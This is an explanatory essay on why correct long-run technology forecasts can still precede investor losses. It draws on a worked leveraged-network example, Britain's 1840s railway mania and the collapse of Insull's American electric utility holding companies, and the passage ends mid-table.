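# Infrastructure overbuilds in transformative technologies: how a correct long-run forecast can precede a crash

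## How a correct forecast can still lose money

An infrastructure overbuild is capacity that companies build so far ahead of paying demand that for years it cannot earn its cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. Overbuilds have accompanied several of the technologies that changed modern economies most, including Britain's railways in the 1840s and the optical fibre that American telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. Both networks went on to carry enormous traffic, but many of the people who invested in them lost money. The data centres that technology companies are now building for artificial intelligence (AI) have made these episodes topical again.

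The optimists in such episodes were often right about the technology. They relied on an adoption forecast, a prediction of how many people will use a technology, or how much they will use it, by a given date. Such a forecast can come true while the people who believed it suffer a capital loss, a fall in the value of the shares or debt that financed the assets.

In 1999, near the top of the internet share boom, the American investor Warren Buffett used two older industries to show that investors can lose money even when they are right about a technology's growth. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) reports that there had been at least 2,000 makes of car in the history of the American industry. By the 1990s three American car companies remained, and Buffett had a low opinion of those as investments too. Aviation had done even worse. By his reckoning, the country's airlines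 had together made no money between the beginning of flight and 1992. Someone who correctly foresaw in 1905 how much Americans would drive would still not have known which of the 2,000 makes to invest in. Buffett chose the two industries to support his argument, so they show that a correct forecast can lose money but not how often this happens.

### Five claims that people run together

Somebody who buys shares because a technology "is going to be huge" has made at least five claims:

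1. The technology will matter.
2. People will use it this much by this date.
3. Users will pay this price for it.
4. These particular firms will collect the revenue.
5. Today's share price is below the value of that revenue, after costs.

A forecast that a technology will matter is the easiest of these to get right but the least useful to an investor, because it gives no date or amount. The adoption forecast gives both, but not a price. Even how to charge may be uncertain. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, describes how the electric lighting industry began selling light before electricity meters existed, when nobody knew whether charging by the lamp, by the watt or by subscription would be most profitable.

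In the early 1920s, American department stores ran radio stations to draw in shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America broadcast to sell its radios. Radio was clearly useful, but according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, observers at the time could not tell whether the great profits would come from broadcasting, making radios or making broadcast equipment. Investors could put money into any of the three.

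Even investors who pick the right part of an industry can lose money if its firms are collectively overpriced. If ten firms each raise money on the promise of a fifth of the market, their promised shares add up to twice the market. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that overconfidence among founders and their backers produces this collective overpricing. The ten firms together cannot be worth their combined price, although one or two may be worth theirs, as Damodaran (2019) allows.

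An investor can also lose money by paying too much for shares in a firm that earns all the revenue its backers expected. As Wang and Chen (2026) write in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, "real technology and inflated valuation can coexist". Conversely, an investor who buys shares at a low enough price can make money even when adoption disappoints.

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) draws similar distinctions among the ways a technology boom can end. The gains may come later than investors hoped. They may come on time but go mostly to users rather than investors. Or the industry may prosper while most of its firms fail. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) also separates the question of whether AI systems keep improving from the question of whether revenue arrives fast enough to justify the investment. Neither work estimates how likely any of these outcomes is.

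### A network whose usage forecast was exact

An invented example shows how a company can lose money even when the adoption forecast is right. A company spends $1,000m on a communications network. Spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings or chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Most of the $1,000m is also a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot get it back if it changes its mind, because buried cable has little other use.

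The company raises $400m by selling shares and borrows the other $600m at 8%. Shareholders own the business and keep whatever is left after everyone else is paid, which may be a lot or nothing. Lenders get no share of the profits, but the company owes them $48m of interest a year, and eventually the $600m itself, however the network performs. If the company misses a payment, it is in default and the lenders can push it into bankruptcy, where they are normally paid before the shareholders.

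Revenue in the first year is $50m. The company's planners expect usage to double every year, and it does. They also expect the price per unit to fall by 20% a year, but it falls by 50%.

| Year | Usage (year 1 = 1) | Planned price (year 1 = 100) | Planned revenue | Actual price (year 1 = 100) | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | $50m | 100 | $50m |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | $80m | 50 | $50m |
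| 3 | 4 | 64 | $128m | 25 | $50m |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | $205m | 12.5 | $50m |
| 5 | 16 | 41 | $328m | 6.25 | $50m |

Under the plan, revenue is multiplied by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, each year. The actual factor is 2 × 0.5, or 1, so revenue stays flat. Over five years the company takes in $250m and owes $240m in interest. That leaves $10m to run the network, before repaying any of the loan.

Suppose running the network costs $20m a year regardless of traffic. The plan allowed for a shortfall of $18m in the first year and a surplus from the second year on. The actual company is $18m short every year, and it defaults unless its shareholders keep putting in money.

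The network keeps running, though, because it brings in $30m a year more than it costs to run, and the $1,000m is spent whether it runs or not. A buyer who wants a 12% return and expects the $30m to continue indefinitely would pay $250m for it. If the lenders receive all of that, they lose $350m and the shareholders lose their entire $400m. The new owner takes over a busy network without the old debt, and can earn 12% at the same prices that ruined the builder.

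Leverage, the financing of assets with borrowed money, determined how that loss was divided between shareholders and lenders. If shareholders had put up the full $1,000m, they would have lost 75% of it and the company would never have defaulted. Because the company borrowed $600m, they lost their entire $400m stake. The total loss was $750m either way, leaving aside the costs of bankruptcy. Leverage also magnifies gains. If the network had turned out to be worth $1,500m, shareholders would have gained 50% without debt. With $600m of debt, their $400m would have become $900m, a gain of 125%.

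In this example, the company would have been in better health if its planners had been right about price and badly wrong about usage. Suppose usage had grown by 35% a year instead of doubling. By year five it would be 3.3 times the first year's level, against a forecast of 16 times. With prices as forecast, revenue that year would still be about $68m, just enough to cover interest and running costs.

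Real markets complicate the comparison because price and usage do not move independently. Usage may have doubled because the price halved. In that case, the adoption forecast came true through price cuts that the forecasters had not foreseen, and those cuts left revenue below what they had expected.

### Being early

Timing can do similar damage with no error about price at all. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, since today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime, and discounting is the method for converting one into the other. At a discount rate of r, a payment that arrives in t years is worth the payment divided by (1 + r)^t today. The value of a whole business is the sum of its future cash flows, each discounted in this way:

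V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash left over after running costs and any further capex in the first year, C₂ is the same for the second year, and so on. In practice, analysts forecast some years one by one and add a single "terminal value" for everything afterwards, as in Wang and Chen's version.

At a discount rate of 12%, income that arrives five years late is worth 1/1.12⁵, or about 57%, of what it would have been worth on time. The delay alone removes about 43% of the value, even if every expected customer eventually arrives and pays the expected price. A forecast that the technology would eventually be everywhere, with no date attached, would still be correct.

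The invented network shows why debt makes delay dangerous. If the original plan had come true and earnings had then held at their year-five level, the network would have been worth about $1,900m at a 12% discount rate. If the whole plan ran five years late, it would be worth about $1,080m, still slightly more than it cost to build. But the company would have to pay $240m of interest over those five years with no revenue coming in, so it could default even though the network was worth building. If lenders instead let the unpaid interest compound at 8%, the $600m debt would grow to about $880m.

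The present value of an investment depends heavily on assumptions about timing, amount and discount rate. *Decoding the AI Bubble*, by Benartzi and Puntoni, starts with $100 of value that arrives in five years, which is worth $62 today at a 10% discount rate. Doubling the wait, halving the amount and doubling the discount rate reduces the present value to $8. The longer wait alone reduces it from $62 to $39. The paper also cites Pets.com, an online retailer that correctly expected people to buy pet food online but went into liquidation within a year of going public.

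A rise in the discount rate can hurt investors even when their growth forecast is correct. Between the end of 1964 and the end of 1981, the American economy grew by 370% in money terms, while the Dow Jones index of large company shares rose only from 874 to 875. Buffett and Loomis attribute this mainly to the rise in long-term government bond yields from just over 4% to more than 15%, which lowered the present value of future profits. Weak profits at the end of the period also held share prices down. An investor in the index who had correctly forecast economic growth in 1964 would have collected dividends for seventeen years but made almost no capital gain, even before inflation.

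### What "bubble" means

People often call all of these outcomes bubbles, a word with two common meanings. In the older usage, a bubble is a steep rise in price followed by a collapse. Most economists prefer to define it as a price above fundamental value, which is the discounted value of the cash that owners can expect the asset to pay out. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) reviewed 122 well-cited papers. Of the 110 that defined the term, 92 used fundamental value, 31 used a rise in price and 11 used a crash, and some combined these. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, adds to the definition that owners pay more than fundamental value because they believe they can resell at an even higher price.

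The definitions can conflict. A boom and bust can occur without overpricing if reasonable expectations rise and then fall. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, notes that many steep booms do not collapse. It also notes that a collapse does not prove the earlier price was unsustainable, since a separate shock may have caused it.

Nobody can observe fundamental value. Baumann and Janischewski estimate that checking a price against the cash an asset actually paid takes about 30 years. The economist Eugene Fama, who defends the view that markets price things sensibly, said that the word "bubble" "drives me nuts". In the late 1990s, he argued, most people expected the internet to revolutionise business, and so expected companies with a head start in it to do very well. That is a fair account of what people believed, but it assumes that if a technology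 matters, particular firms will collect the revenue. Investors lost a good deal of money on that assumption.

Because someone can always find a story that makes a price look rational, Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only when many novice investors had entered the market and an identifiable narrative had spread. These conditions are easier to check against old newspapers than a profit forecast is, but they describe the investors rather than the price.

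An overbuild differs from a bubble because it concerns physical capacity rather than the price of a claim on that capacity. According to EconoFact, the two usually occur together, but they don't have to. If it was reasonable to expect the price to fall 20% a year when the hypothetical company built its network, then paying $1,000m for a network that appeared to be worth $1,900m was not a bubble in the economists' sense, even though investors lost three quarters of their money.

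### Does accuracy about adoption predict anything about losses?

The invented network shows that investors can lose money even when their adoption forecast is accurate, but not how often this happens. Investors who were right about usage may still have lost less than those who were wrong, or lenders may have recovered more, because a bankrupt network is worth more if people use it. Testing this against history requires finding out, for each episode, what people forecast and when, what users later paid, which firms received that money, and how much of the construction was financed with debt.

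It also means looking beyond the famous crashes. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the problem to studying the diet of champion racehorses. Finding that every winner ate a lot of oats proves nothing until someone checks what the losers ate. Their study covers 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including some that never attracted a speculative boom. Someone who studied only crashes would find many correct forecasts followed by heavy losses, but couldn't tell whether investors in technologies with worse forecasts did any better.

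## Britain's railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s

Britain had two railway manias within about ten years. A mania here means a period of intense investor excitement, justified or not, in which money pours into an industry and prices rise. In both manias, engineers badly underestimated what the lines would cost, and share prices crashed. People who invested in the 1830s and kept their shares were earning good dividends by the mid-1840s, but most of those who bought railway shares in 1845 lost money. Because the technology, the country and the law were much the same in both manias, comparing them shows fairly clearly which forecast mattered.

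### The crash that investors outlasted

In the early 1830s, nearly all the evidence that large numbers of people would pay to travel by steam train came from one 30-mile line between Liverpool and Manchester. On that evidence, investors committed more than 8% of a year's GDP to new railways in 1835 and 1836. In *This time is different*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) describes how reasonable the doubts were. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to think that the Great Western Railway and the London and Southampton Railway could both be profitable. John Ramsay McCulloch, another leading economist, doubted that half the projects would yield a worthwhile dividend for a long time. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and for several years the sceptics seemed right.

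Construction continued despite the crash because investors had agreed to pay for their shares in instalments. Someone who bought a £50 share might pay a £2 deposit and then owe the other £48 in "calls" of £3 or £5, made whenever the directors needed money. Investors who did not pay could lose their shares or be sued. The heaviest spending therefore came after the crash, in 1838 and 1839, during a financial crisis that nearly closed the Bank of England. By January 1840, shareholders in a group of the main companies, excluding three large lines that were already open, had paid in £18.0m for shares then worth £14.9m. A few holders paid other people to take their shares so that they could avoid future calls.

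Investors who kept paying eventually did well. Odlyzko follows an investor who held one £50 share in the London and Southampton, later the London and South Western, and bought every new share on offer. By June 1835 the investor had paid £10 for a holding worth £5.50. By the end of 1843 they had paid £95.50, nearly twice the original commitment, but the holding was worth £172. In the second half of 1844, dividends were 9.7% a year on the money invested, while government bonds paid about 3%.

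Most lines did worse than that. Campbell (2010) calculates in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* that dividends at established railways averaged 4.3% of paid-in capital at the start of 1843 and rose to 7.2% by July 1847. Promoters had promised 10% to 15%. Odlyzko counts the episode as a success because investors beat the return on comparable assets, which seems fair judging by dividends. Share prices are weaker evidence because the next mania was already pushing them up by 1844.

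Investors did well because revenue was roughly as forecast. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) totals the figures from the historian M. C. Reed's comparison of six railways' 1836 plans with their 1843 results. The lines cost £11.6m instead of the planned £5.7m. Revenue was £841,000 against a forecast of £1,046,000, and Odlyzko estimates that growth over the next two years brought it to within 5% or 10% of the forecast. Profit in 1843 was 4.5% of the money spent, less than half the promised 10.3% but still more than government bonds paid.

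### A larger boom and a longer fall

The good dividends of the mid-1840s persuaded investors to try again. Britain had only about 2,000 miles of line in service when the boom began. A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year is a measure of the boom. It rose from 805 miles in 1844 to 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 1,354 in 1847, 371 in 1848 and 8 in 1850.

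Share prices turned well before railway spending did. A standard index cited in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 by the end of 1849. The record approvals of 1846 were for schemes that promoters had submitted by November 1845, not long after the market's peak. Building took longer still, so spending did not peak until 1847, when it reached about £44m, compared with a national government budget of about £50m.

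Calls explain why people paid so much into a falling market. Suppose an investor has put down £5 on a £50 share and then learns that the finished line will be worth only £30 a share. With £45 still to pay, the share is worth minus £15. The buyer of a fully paid share could lose no more than the purchase price, but this investor must find another £45 or pay somebody to take over the obligation. Campbell and Turner (2012) explain in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that people who received shares directly from the promoters were liable for all later calls once Parliament approved the company.

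Shareholders could still vote to abandon a project, and many did. Parliament approved roughly 8,000 miles of railway during the mania, and companies had built about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). But a half-built railway earned nothing, so once most of the money was gone, it made sense to spend the rest even for a small return. Even in 1850, investors put in more than in any year before 1845. Calls made investors finish lines in both decades, but only the lines of the 1830s turned out to pay.

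The table gives Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry as the new lines opened, which he takes from a Victorian history of prices. The last column is his mileage multiplied by his revenue per mile, so it is approximate.

| Year | Miles in service | Construction cost per mile | Annual revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £35,700 | £3,280 | £7.3m |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £35,000 | £3,470 | £8.8m |
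| 1846 | 3,142 | £31,800 | £3,300 | £10.4m |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £31,700 | £2,870 | £11.3m |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £34,200 | £2,560 | £13.1m |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £35,200 | £2,100 | £12.6m |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £35,200 | £2,080 | £13.8m |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £35,100 | £2,220 | £15.3m |

Between 1845 and 1850 total revenue grew by more than half, so demand for railways was rising. But mileage grew by 161%, and revenue per mile fell by 40%. Annual revenue fell from 9.9% of the network's construction cost to 5.9%. If running costs stayed at 42% of revenue, a contemporary estimate for 1845, the return on construction cost fell from about 5.7% to 3.4%.

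Even 3.4% overstates what the new lines earned, because the older ones seem to have kept their traffic. The added revenue came to about £1,200 for each new mile. Promoters had promised an average of £2,000, and many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. The promoters had also promised to build for about £20,000 a mile, but the new miles cost around £35,000. On those figures, the new lines earned about 2% a year, less than a government bond.

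The York and North Midland Railway, in which the Brontë sisters had put most of their money, earned much less on its newer lines. A committee the company set up to investigate its finances found that, after interest on debt, the lines Parliament had authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65%, those from 1845 were earning 4.15%, and those from 1846 were earning 0.07%. Charlotte Brontë wrote in late 1849 that her shares, originally £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

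The York and North Midland figures also help explain why the expansion of the 1840s reduced the returns on the successful railways of the 1830s. The old lines were still profitable, but their owners had used them to build branches and buy neighbouring railways, so the profits now had to support a great deal of track that earned little. Campbell's price index for the established railways rose from 1,000 at the start of 1843 to 1,718 in August 1845, and ended 1850 at 727. Even with dividends included, investors made almost nothing over the eight years.

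Ordinary shareholders bore most of the loss. Parliament limited how much railways could borrow, so very few went bankrupt, and lenders and owners of preference shares (which receive their dividends first) mostly escaped. Recovery was slow. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10%, but ordinary dividends averaged about 2.8% between 1849 and 1858, by one estimate that Odlyzko quotes. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways "great failures" commercially, though it praised them as engineering.

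### The East Anglian Railway

The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. One group of promoters planned three lines, Parliament approved all three in 1845, and they merged to form the East Anglian in 1847.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles (end of 1848) |
| Construction cost | £764,400 | £1,247,382 |
| Cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Annual revenue | £93,074 | £46,694 (1855) |
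| Revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 |
| Annual profit | £58,506 | about £29,000 |
| Return on construction cost | 7.7% | about 2.4% |

The profit in the right-hand column assumes that running costs took 37% of revenue, as the promoters had planned. If costs took more, the return was even lower. By 1855 the ordinary shareholders had not received a dividend, and even some preference shareholders were receiving less than the company had promised.

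The two errors compounded each other. The return would have been about 3.7% if costs had doubled but revenue per mile had matched the forecast, and about 4.9% if only revenue had missed, so the engineers' cost estimates did more damage here than the demand forecasts. But costs had also roughly doubled in the 1830s, and investors had survived that because the expected revenue came in.

### How the traffic takers counted

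The revenue forecasts came from specialists called traffic takers. Members of Parliament wanted evidence that a line would pay, partly because they feared that a company would dig up some landowner's estate and then run out of money. Promoters hired traffic takers to provide it. Their method dated from the hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. Observers stood at chosen points on the roads, day and night, usually for two weeks, and counted the stagecoaches. They typically allowed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. The traffic taker then worked out:

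Passenger revenue = 2 × coach passengers × average journey in miles × fare per mile

The fare was usually two pence, at 240 pence to the pound. The estimates also included goods already moving by road in the line's direction, but only passenger numbers were doubled. The doubling allowed for people who would start to travel because the train was faster and cheaper, and there was very little evidence for it. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had carried about 450 people a day, and the railway was soon carrying up to 1,200. The promoters of the London and Birmingham rounded that increase down to a doubling, Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters copied them.

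Odlyzko shows that the method worked in the 1830s because its errors cancelled. The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 256,000 passengers in the first half of 1843, 50% more than forecast. But they paid 1.31 pence a mile instead of 2 pence and travelled an average of 23 miles instead of 29, which implies that passenger revenue was about 21% below forecast. The traffic takers had also not allowed for growth after the first year or so, and that growth made up most of the shortfall. In 1844–45 the line's total revenue was 7% below forecast.

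Investors drew the wrong lesson from this record. In the 1840s people often said that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations", and for passenger numbers this was true. The lines that merged into the Midland Railway were forecast to carry 551,000 passengers a year and carried 1.81 million in 1845. But passengers made shorter and cheaper trips than the planners had assumed, so railway revenue only roughly met the forecast. The return on capital was less than half what promoters had promised. Many investors noticed only the passenger numbers. They came to treat the traffic takers' estimates as a safe minimum, and to expect returns of 10% from lines for which the traffic takers forecast about 7%.

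In the 1840s the errors no longer cancelled out, mainly because several companies counted the same travellers. Suppose three railways each propose to cover part of a coach journey between two towns by a different route, and each company's traffic taker counts all the coach passengers as future customers. Any one of the three forecasts might be reasonable if the other two lines were never built, but adding them together counts the same fares three times. In the 1830s there were fewer lines and most journeys turned out to be local, so the railways hardly competed. By the late 1840s the lines ran close together. The promoters of a line to Harrogate had expected £20,000 a year, but it took £10,557 because the town by then had three lines.

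Short journeys also hurt the new lines because most investors thought of railways as linking distant cities. The average trip in the mid-1840s was only about 15 miles, but these investors paid for "direct" lines that saved time between the two ends and missed the towns in between, and for branches meant to feed long-distance passengers onto the main line.

Odlyzko estimates the resulting revenue shortfall at a third or more. By the traffic takers' ratios, the 4,000 miles companies built should have brought in about £9.1m a year by 1850, but they brought in £6m at most. He thinks revenue would have been less than half the forecast if companies had built all 8,000 miles.

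Anyone could have checked the forecasts against the country's total coach traffic, because the government taxed coaches and kept records of their capacity. The statistician George Porter had used those records to estimate that people travelled 358 million miles by stagecoach in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives about £6m for the whole country. The schemes that Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846 implied total railway revenue of at least £24m. Goods would have supplied some of this, but the business plans relied mainly on passengers. Revenue of £24m might still have been possible if people travelled far more than twice as much, but the individual forecasts could not all be right under the doubling rule that had produced them.

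### Why fraud was not the main cause

Many people at the time blamed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, whom the newspapers called the "Railway King". In early 1849 investigators showed that he had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko accepts these findings but thinks they explain little. Share prices had been falling for more than three years before Hudson was exposed. Companies with honest managers also saw their profits plunge when they expanded. Directors who skimmed money from building contracts may have raised costs a little, but costs per mile did not fall after the crash, when shareholders watched closely and professional accountants checked the books.

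In 1848 a pamphleteer named Arthur Smith had made the broader claim that no railway earned real profits and that all of them paid dividends out of new investors' money. If so, dividends should have stopped when the new money did. But new investment nearly stopped in the early 1850s, and the major lines kept paying dividends, though smaller ones.

Some accounts misled investors without being clearly fraudulent, because there were no accounting standards to break. Odlyzko gives the example of a company with 100 miles of line that sells new shares to build another 200 miles of branches. The new shares earn no dividend until their whole branch is open. When 250 miles are running, the company counts the revenue from all 250 but divides it among the owners of only 150, because the other 100 miles are on branches that are still incomplete. The old shareholders get a high dividend, which falls once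 the remaining branches open and their shares qualify. This kind of accounting hid the shortage of revenue for a time but did not cause it.

### Were the investors deluded?

Odlyzko calls the mania a "collective hallucination", meaning that investors had the facts and ignored them. He calculates that the railways open and the lines Parliament had approved by August 1846 required more than £200m of capital in total. A 10% dividend on that sum would require £20m of profit a year, or £30m of revenue if running costs took a third of it. He puts actual revenue in 1845 at £6m, though his later table implies about £8.8m. Even from the higher figure, revenue had to more than triple in about five years to support that dividend, but it grew by 56%.

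He also argues that investors at the height of the boom were implicitly counting on £60m. That figure is less reliable, because it combines the amount that enthusiasts hoped to build with the dividend that shareholders hoped to receive, and few people can have considered the two together. The £30m figure is based on Acts that Parliament had already passed, and it is enough to support his argument.

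Campbell disagrees. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the established railways with 20 large companies in other industries, such as banks, insurers and canals, to test whether railway shares cost more than other shares with similar dividends, growth and risk. Judged on current dividends alone, railway shares were overpriced in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the formula. When he also included the changes in dividends over the following two years, the overpricing disappeared. He concludes that investors priced the shares sensibly and that dividends then fell unexpectedly.

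The choice of a two-year window matters a great deal because share prices peaked in August 1845 and dividends in July 1847. Judging investors at the top of the market over two years credits them with foreseeing the rise in dividends but leaves out the fall. When Campbell extended the window to five years, railways again looked overpriced, in 9 to 17 weeks. He concludes that investors forecast the near future well and the later years badly. That may be right, but the value of a share also depends on dividends in those later years.

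Dividends were also a poor measure of a railway's health. They rose to their peak between 1845 and 1847 even though revenue per mile fell by 17%, because the old shares were not yet bearing the full cost of the new branches. A buyer in 1847 who compared a share's price only with its dividend would have missed this worrying fall in revenue per mile. Bad luck explains little of the fall. A failed harvest and the financial crisis of 1847 hurt the economy, but in 1851 revenue per mile was still 36% below its 1845 level.

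Campbell's result is more convincing when read narrowly. He studied only railways that were already running in 1843, and their own lines kept earning well. His finding that their shares were not far out of line with other companies' shares is little evidence of whether it was sensible to spend some £180m on new track over the following decade.

Campbell and Turner used lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 to examine whether the mania's investors were naive. Women and clergymen, often stereotyped as gullible investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and the richest 1% of subscribers supplied 31.3%. Members of the promoters' committees supplied 18.5% of the capital for the schemes they were promoting, and the railways they picked did worse in the long run than those picked by other investors. This is hard to reconcile with a plot by insiders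 to cheat the public.

The 1846 list, however, included only people who had subscribed £2,000 or more, which leaves out small investors at the height of the boom. Subscribers could also sell at a profit as soon as trading began, and the lists don't record who bought from them. To see how people who bought and sold in the market fared, Campbell and Turner studied the Great Western Railway, an established company whose shareholder records survive. More of its investors lost money than gained, mostly because so many bought for the first time between 1845 and 1848. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to lose money.

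Odlyzko argues that capable people shared the mistake, so pointing to investors' experience does little to rebut him. His examples include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, who doubted the railways of the 1830s and then invested in the 1840s. A merchant who knew his district well might judge one line's prospects accurately and still not know how many other companies were counting on the same passengers.

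An incident in August 1846 supports both sides. George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North Western Railway, told shareholders he personally thought the company could not maintain its 10% dividend once the new lines were finished. Some left the meeting in a hurry to sell. The shares, which had traded at £234 to £236 the day before, fell to about £223 within two days. Investors clearly cared about dividends, as Campbell maintains, but they could have worked out what Glyn told them from the mileage under construction.

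Even the mania's critics mostly assumed that the finished lines would pay. *The Times* and the *Economist* warned instead that railways would drain capital from the rest of the economy. Charles Mackay, whose *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* is still the best-known account of earlier bubbles, wrote in October 1845 that the railways' foundation was "broad and secure" and that they were a necessity of the age. He was right in the long run. Enthusiasts in 1845 expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles within about six years, and Britain and Ireland did reach about 24,000 miles, but not until the early 1920s. In 1905 the railways took in £109m, far more than the £60m that Odlyzko says the most hopeful investors of the mania expected. At a 5% discount rate, though, income that arrives fifty years late is worth less than a tenth of what it would have been worth on time.

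## Electric utility holding companies in the United States, 1920s to 1935

American electric utilities had much steadier revenue than Britain's new railways of the 1840s, which earned too little per mile to reward their investors. In the Great Depression, manufacturers' revenue fell by 63% but electric utilities' fell by only 6%, according to *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005). Even so, Middle West Utilities, whose subsidiaries served 5,321 towns, collapsed in April 1932. People kept using the electricity, but many investors in companies like Middle West lost their savings.

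### Why utilities had owners in layers

Middle West was a holding company, meaning its business was owning shares in other companies. The power stations and wires belonged to operating companies, which sold electricity to the public. Between 1922 and 1927 the number of operating companies fell from 6,355 to 4,409 as they merged, while electric holding companies rose from 102 to 180.

There were sound reasons to group utilities under holding companies. Larger power stations generated electricity more cheaply, and lower prices attracted the customers who justified still larger stations. In Chicago the price fell from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909. A small town's utility could rarely afford a large station and paid more to borrow. A holding company could raise money on better terms, plan a network across town boundaries and share engineers among its utilities.

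Other reasons had less to do with electricity. State commissions regulated the operating companies' prices, but nobody regulated the holding companies. A holding company could set up a service company that charged its own utilities for management and engineering, and critics suspected that excessive fees were raising customers' bills. Promoters also made money by selling shares and bonds, so they bid against each other for utilities to add to their groups. The economist James Bonbright thought some had paid so much that they could never earn an adequate return without charging customers extortionate rates.

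Holding companies raised most of their money from bonds and preferred shares. Preferred shares usually carried no vote, so promoters who kept enough of the common shares could control a group while investing very little in it.

### The arithmetic of a pyramid

Suppose an operating company has plant worth $1,000m and has borrowed 60% of that. A lower holding company buys all its shares, borrowing 60% of the price, and a top holding company buys the lower one in the same way. The top company's owners then have equity of $64m, or 6.4% of the plant's value (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

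| Company | Assets | Debt | Owners' stake | Stake if the plant loses 6.4% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $1,000m | $600m | $400m | $336m |
| Lower holding company | $400m | $240m | $160m | $96m |
| Top holding company | $160m | $96m | $64m | $0 |

No company in the chain has borrowed more than 60% of the value of what it owns, but together they have borrowed $936m against $1,000m of plant. A 6.4% fall in the plant's value therefore wipes out the top company's shareholders. If the fall is 10%, the top company's lenders also lose $36m of their $96m. The lower holding company's lenders lose money only if the plant's value falls by more than 16%, and the operating company's lenders only if it falls by more than 40%.

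Income works similarly. If the plant earns $80m a year after running costs and all the debt costs 6%, the top company's shareholders receive about $24m, a return of 37%. If the plant's earnings fall by 30%, the shareholders receive nothing. A much smaller fall in revenue can cause this, because many of a utility's costs are fixed. With revenue of $200m and fixed costs of $120m, a 12% fall in revenue cuts earnings by 30%.

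A promoter who wants only control needs much less than $64m. If each holding company buys half the shares of the company below, and the promoter buys half the shares of the top company, the promoter can control the $1,000m of plant with about $8m. Cudahy and Henderson cite an estimate that Samuel Insull, who ran Middle West, controlled at least $500m of assets in 1930 with about $27m of capital. Other estimates differ widely, partly because share prices were changing fast.

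### The rise and fall of Insull's group

Insull had been Thomas Edison's secretary before he took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892 and built it into a near-monopoly in the city. He formed Middle West in 1912 to buy utilities elsewhere. By the mid-1920s his holding companies operated in 32 states and supplied about an eighth of the country's electricity and gas.

The holding companies sold many of their securities to their own customers. The pitch for utility bonds was "if the light shines, you know your money is safe". That was reasonable advice about the bonds of a well-run operating company, but a holding company several layers up could fail even while the operating companies kept supplying electricity.

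In 1928 Insull discovered that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had bought several times as many shares in the group as Insull owned. Fearing a takeover, Insull put two more companies on top of the pyramid, Insull Utility Investments and, in September 1929, Corporation Securities. Each owned a large block of the other's shares, and below them were six layers of holding and operating companies. The two new companies were created to keep Insull in control, so the borrowing they added had little to do with any forecast of electricity demand.

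Insull took on more debt after the stock market crash of October 1929. President Hoover had urged industry to keep investing, and Insull promised another $200m of construction, which he had to finance largely with debt. In 1930 he also agreed to pay Eaton $56m for his shares. The Chicago banks could not lend the full amount, so Insull borrowed $20m in New York and pledged shares as security. When share prices fell, he had to pledge more. By the end of 1931 the two top companies had pledged their entire portfolios, and the bankers were in control.

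Until then the group had never missed an interest or dividend payment, which helps explain why the collapse surprised so many investors. A few months later Middle West went into receivership, in which a court appoints managers for a company that cannot pay its debts. Time magazine reported that the immediate cause was the company's unsecured notes, $10m of which would fall due on 1 June. The Northern Advocate's *Spectacular Collapse* (1932) called it the largest receivership in American history and reported Insull's assurance that the big utilities under his management would not suffer.

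In 1929 an auditor objected that Insull's group was inflating its profits by counting dividends paid in new shares at their market price, but the practice continued. After the bankers took control, their auditors replaced Insull's depreciation method with a stricter one, under which Middle West had never made a profit. Other accountants testified at Insull's trial that his bookkeeping was sound. The jury acquitted him, and two later criminal trials also ended without a conviction.

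Fraud played a larger role at Associated Gas & Electric, another large holding company. *Howard Hopson's billion dollar fraud* (2018) describes how Hopson enriched himself through illegal transactions while trying to save the company. But a pyramid as heavily indebted as Insull's could fail without fraud.

### How far electricity use fell

The table uses annual sales and average prices from Gould (1946), in *Electric Light and Power*. Revenue is sales multiplied by average price.

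| Year | Total sales (billion kWh) | Household sales | Large commercial and industrial sales | Average price per kWh | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 56.1 | 6.7 | 32.0 | 2.71¢ | $1,520m |
| 1929 | 75.3 | 9.5 | 43.0 | 2.58¢ | $1,939m |
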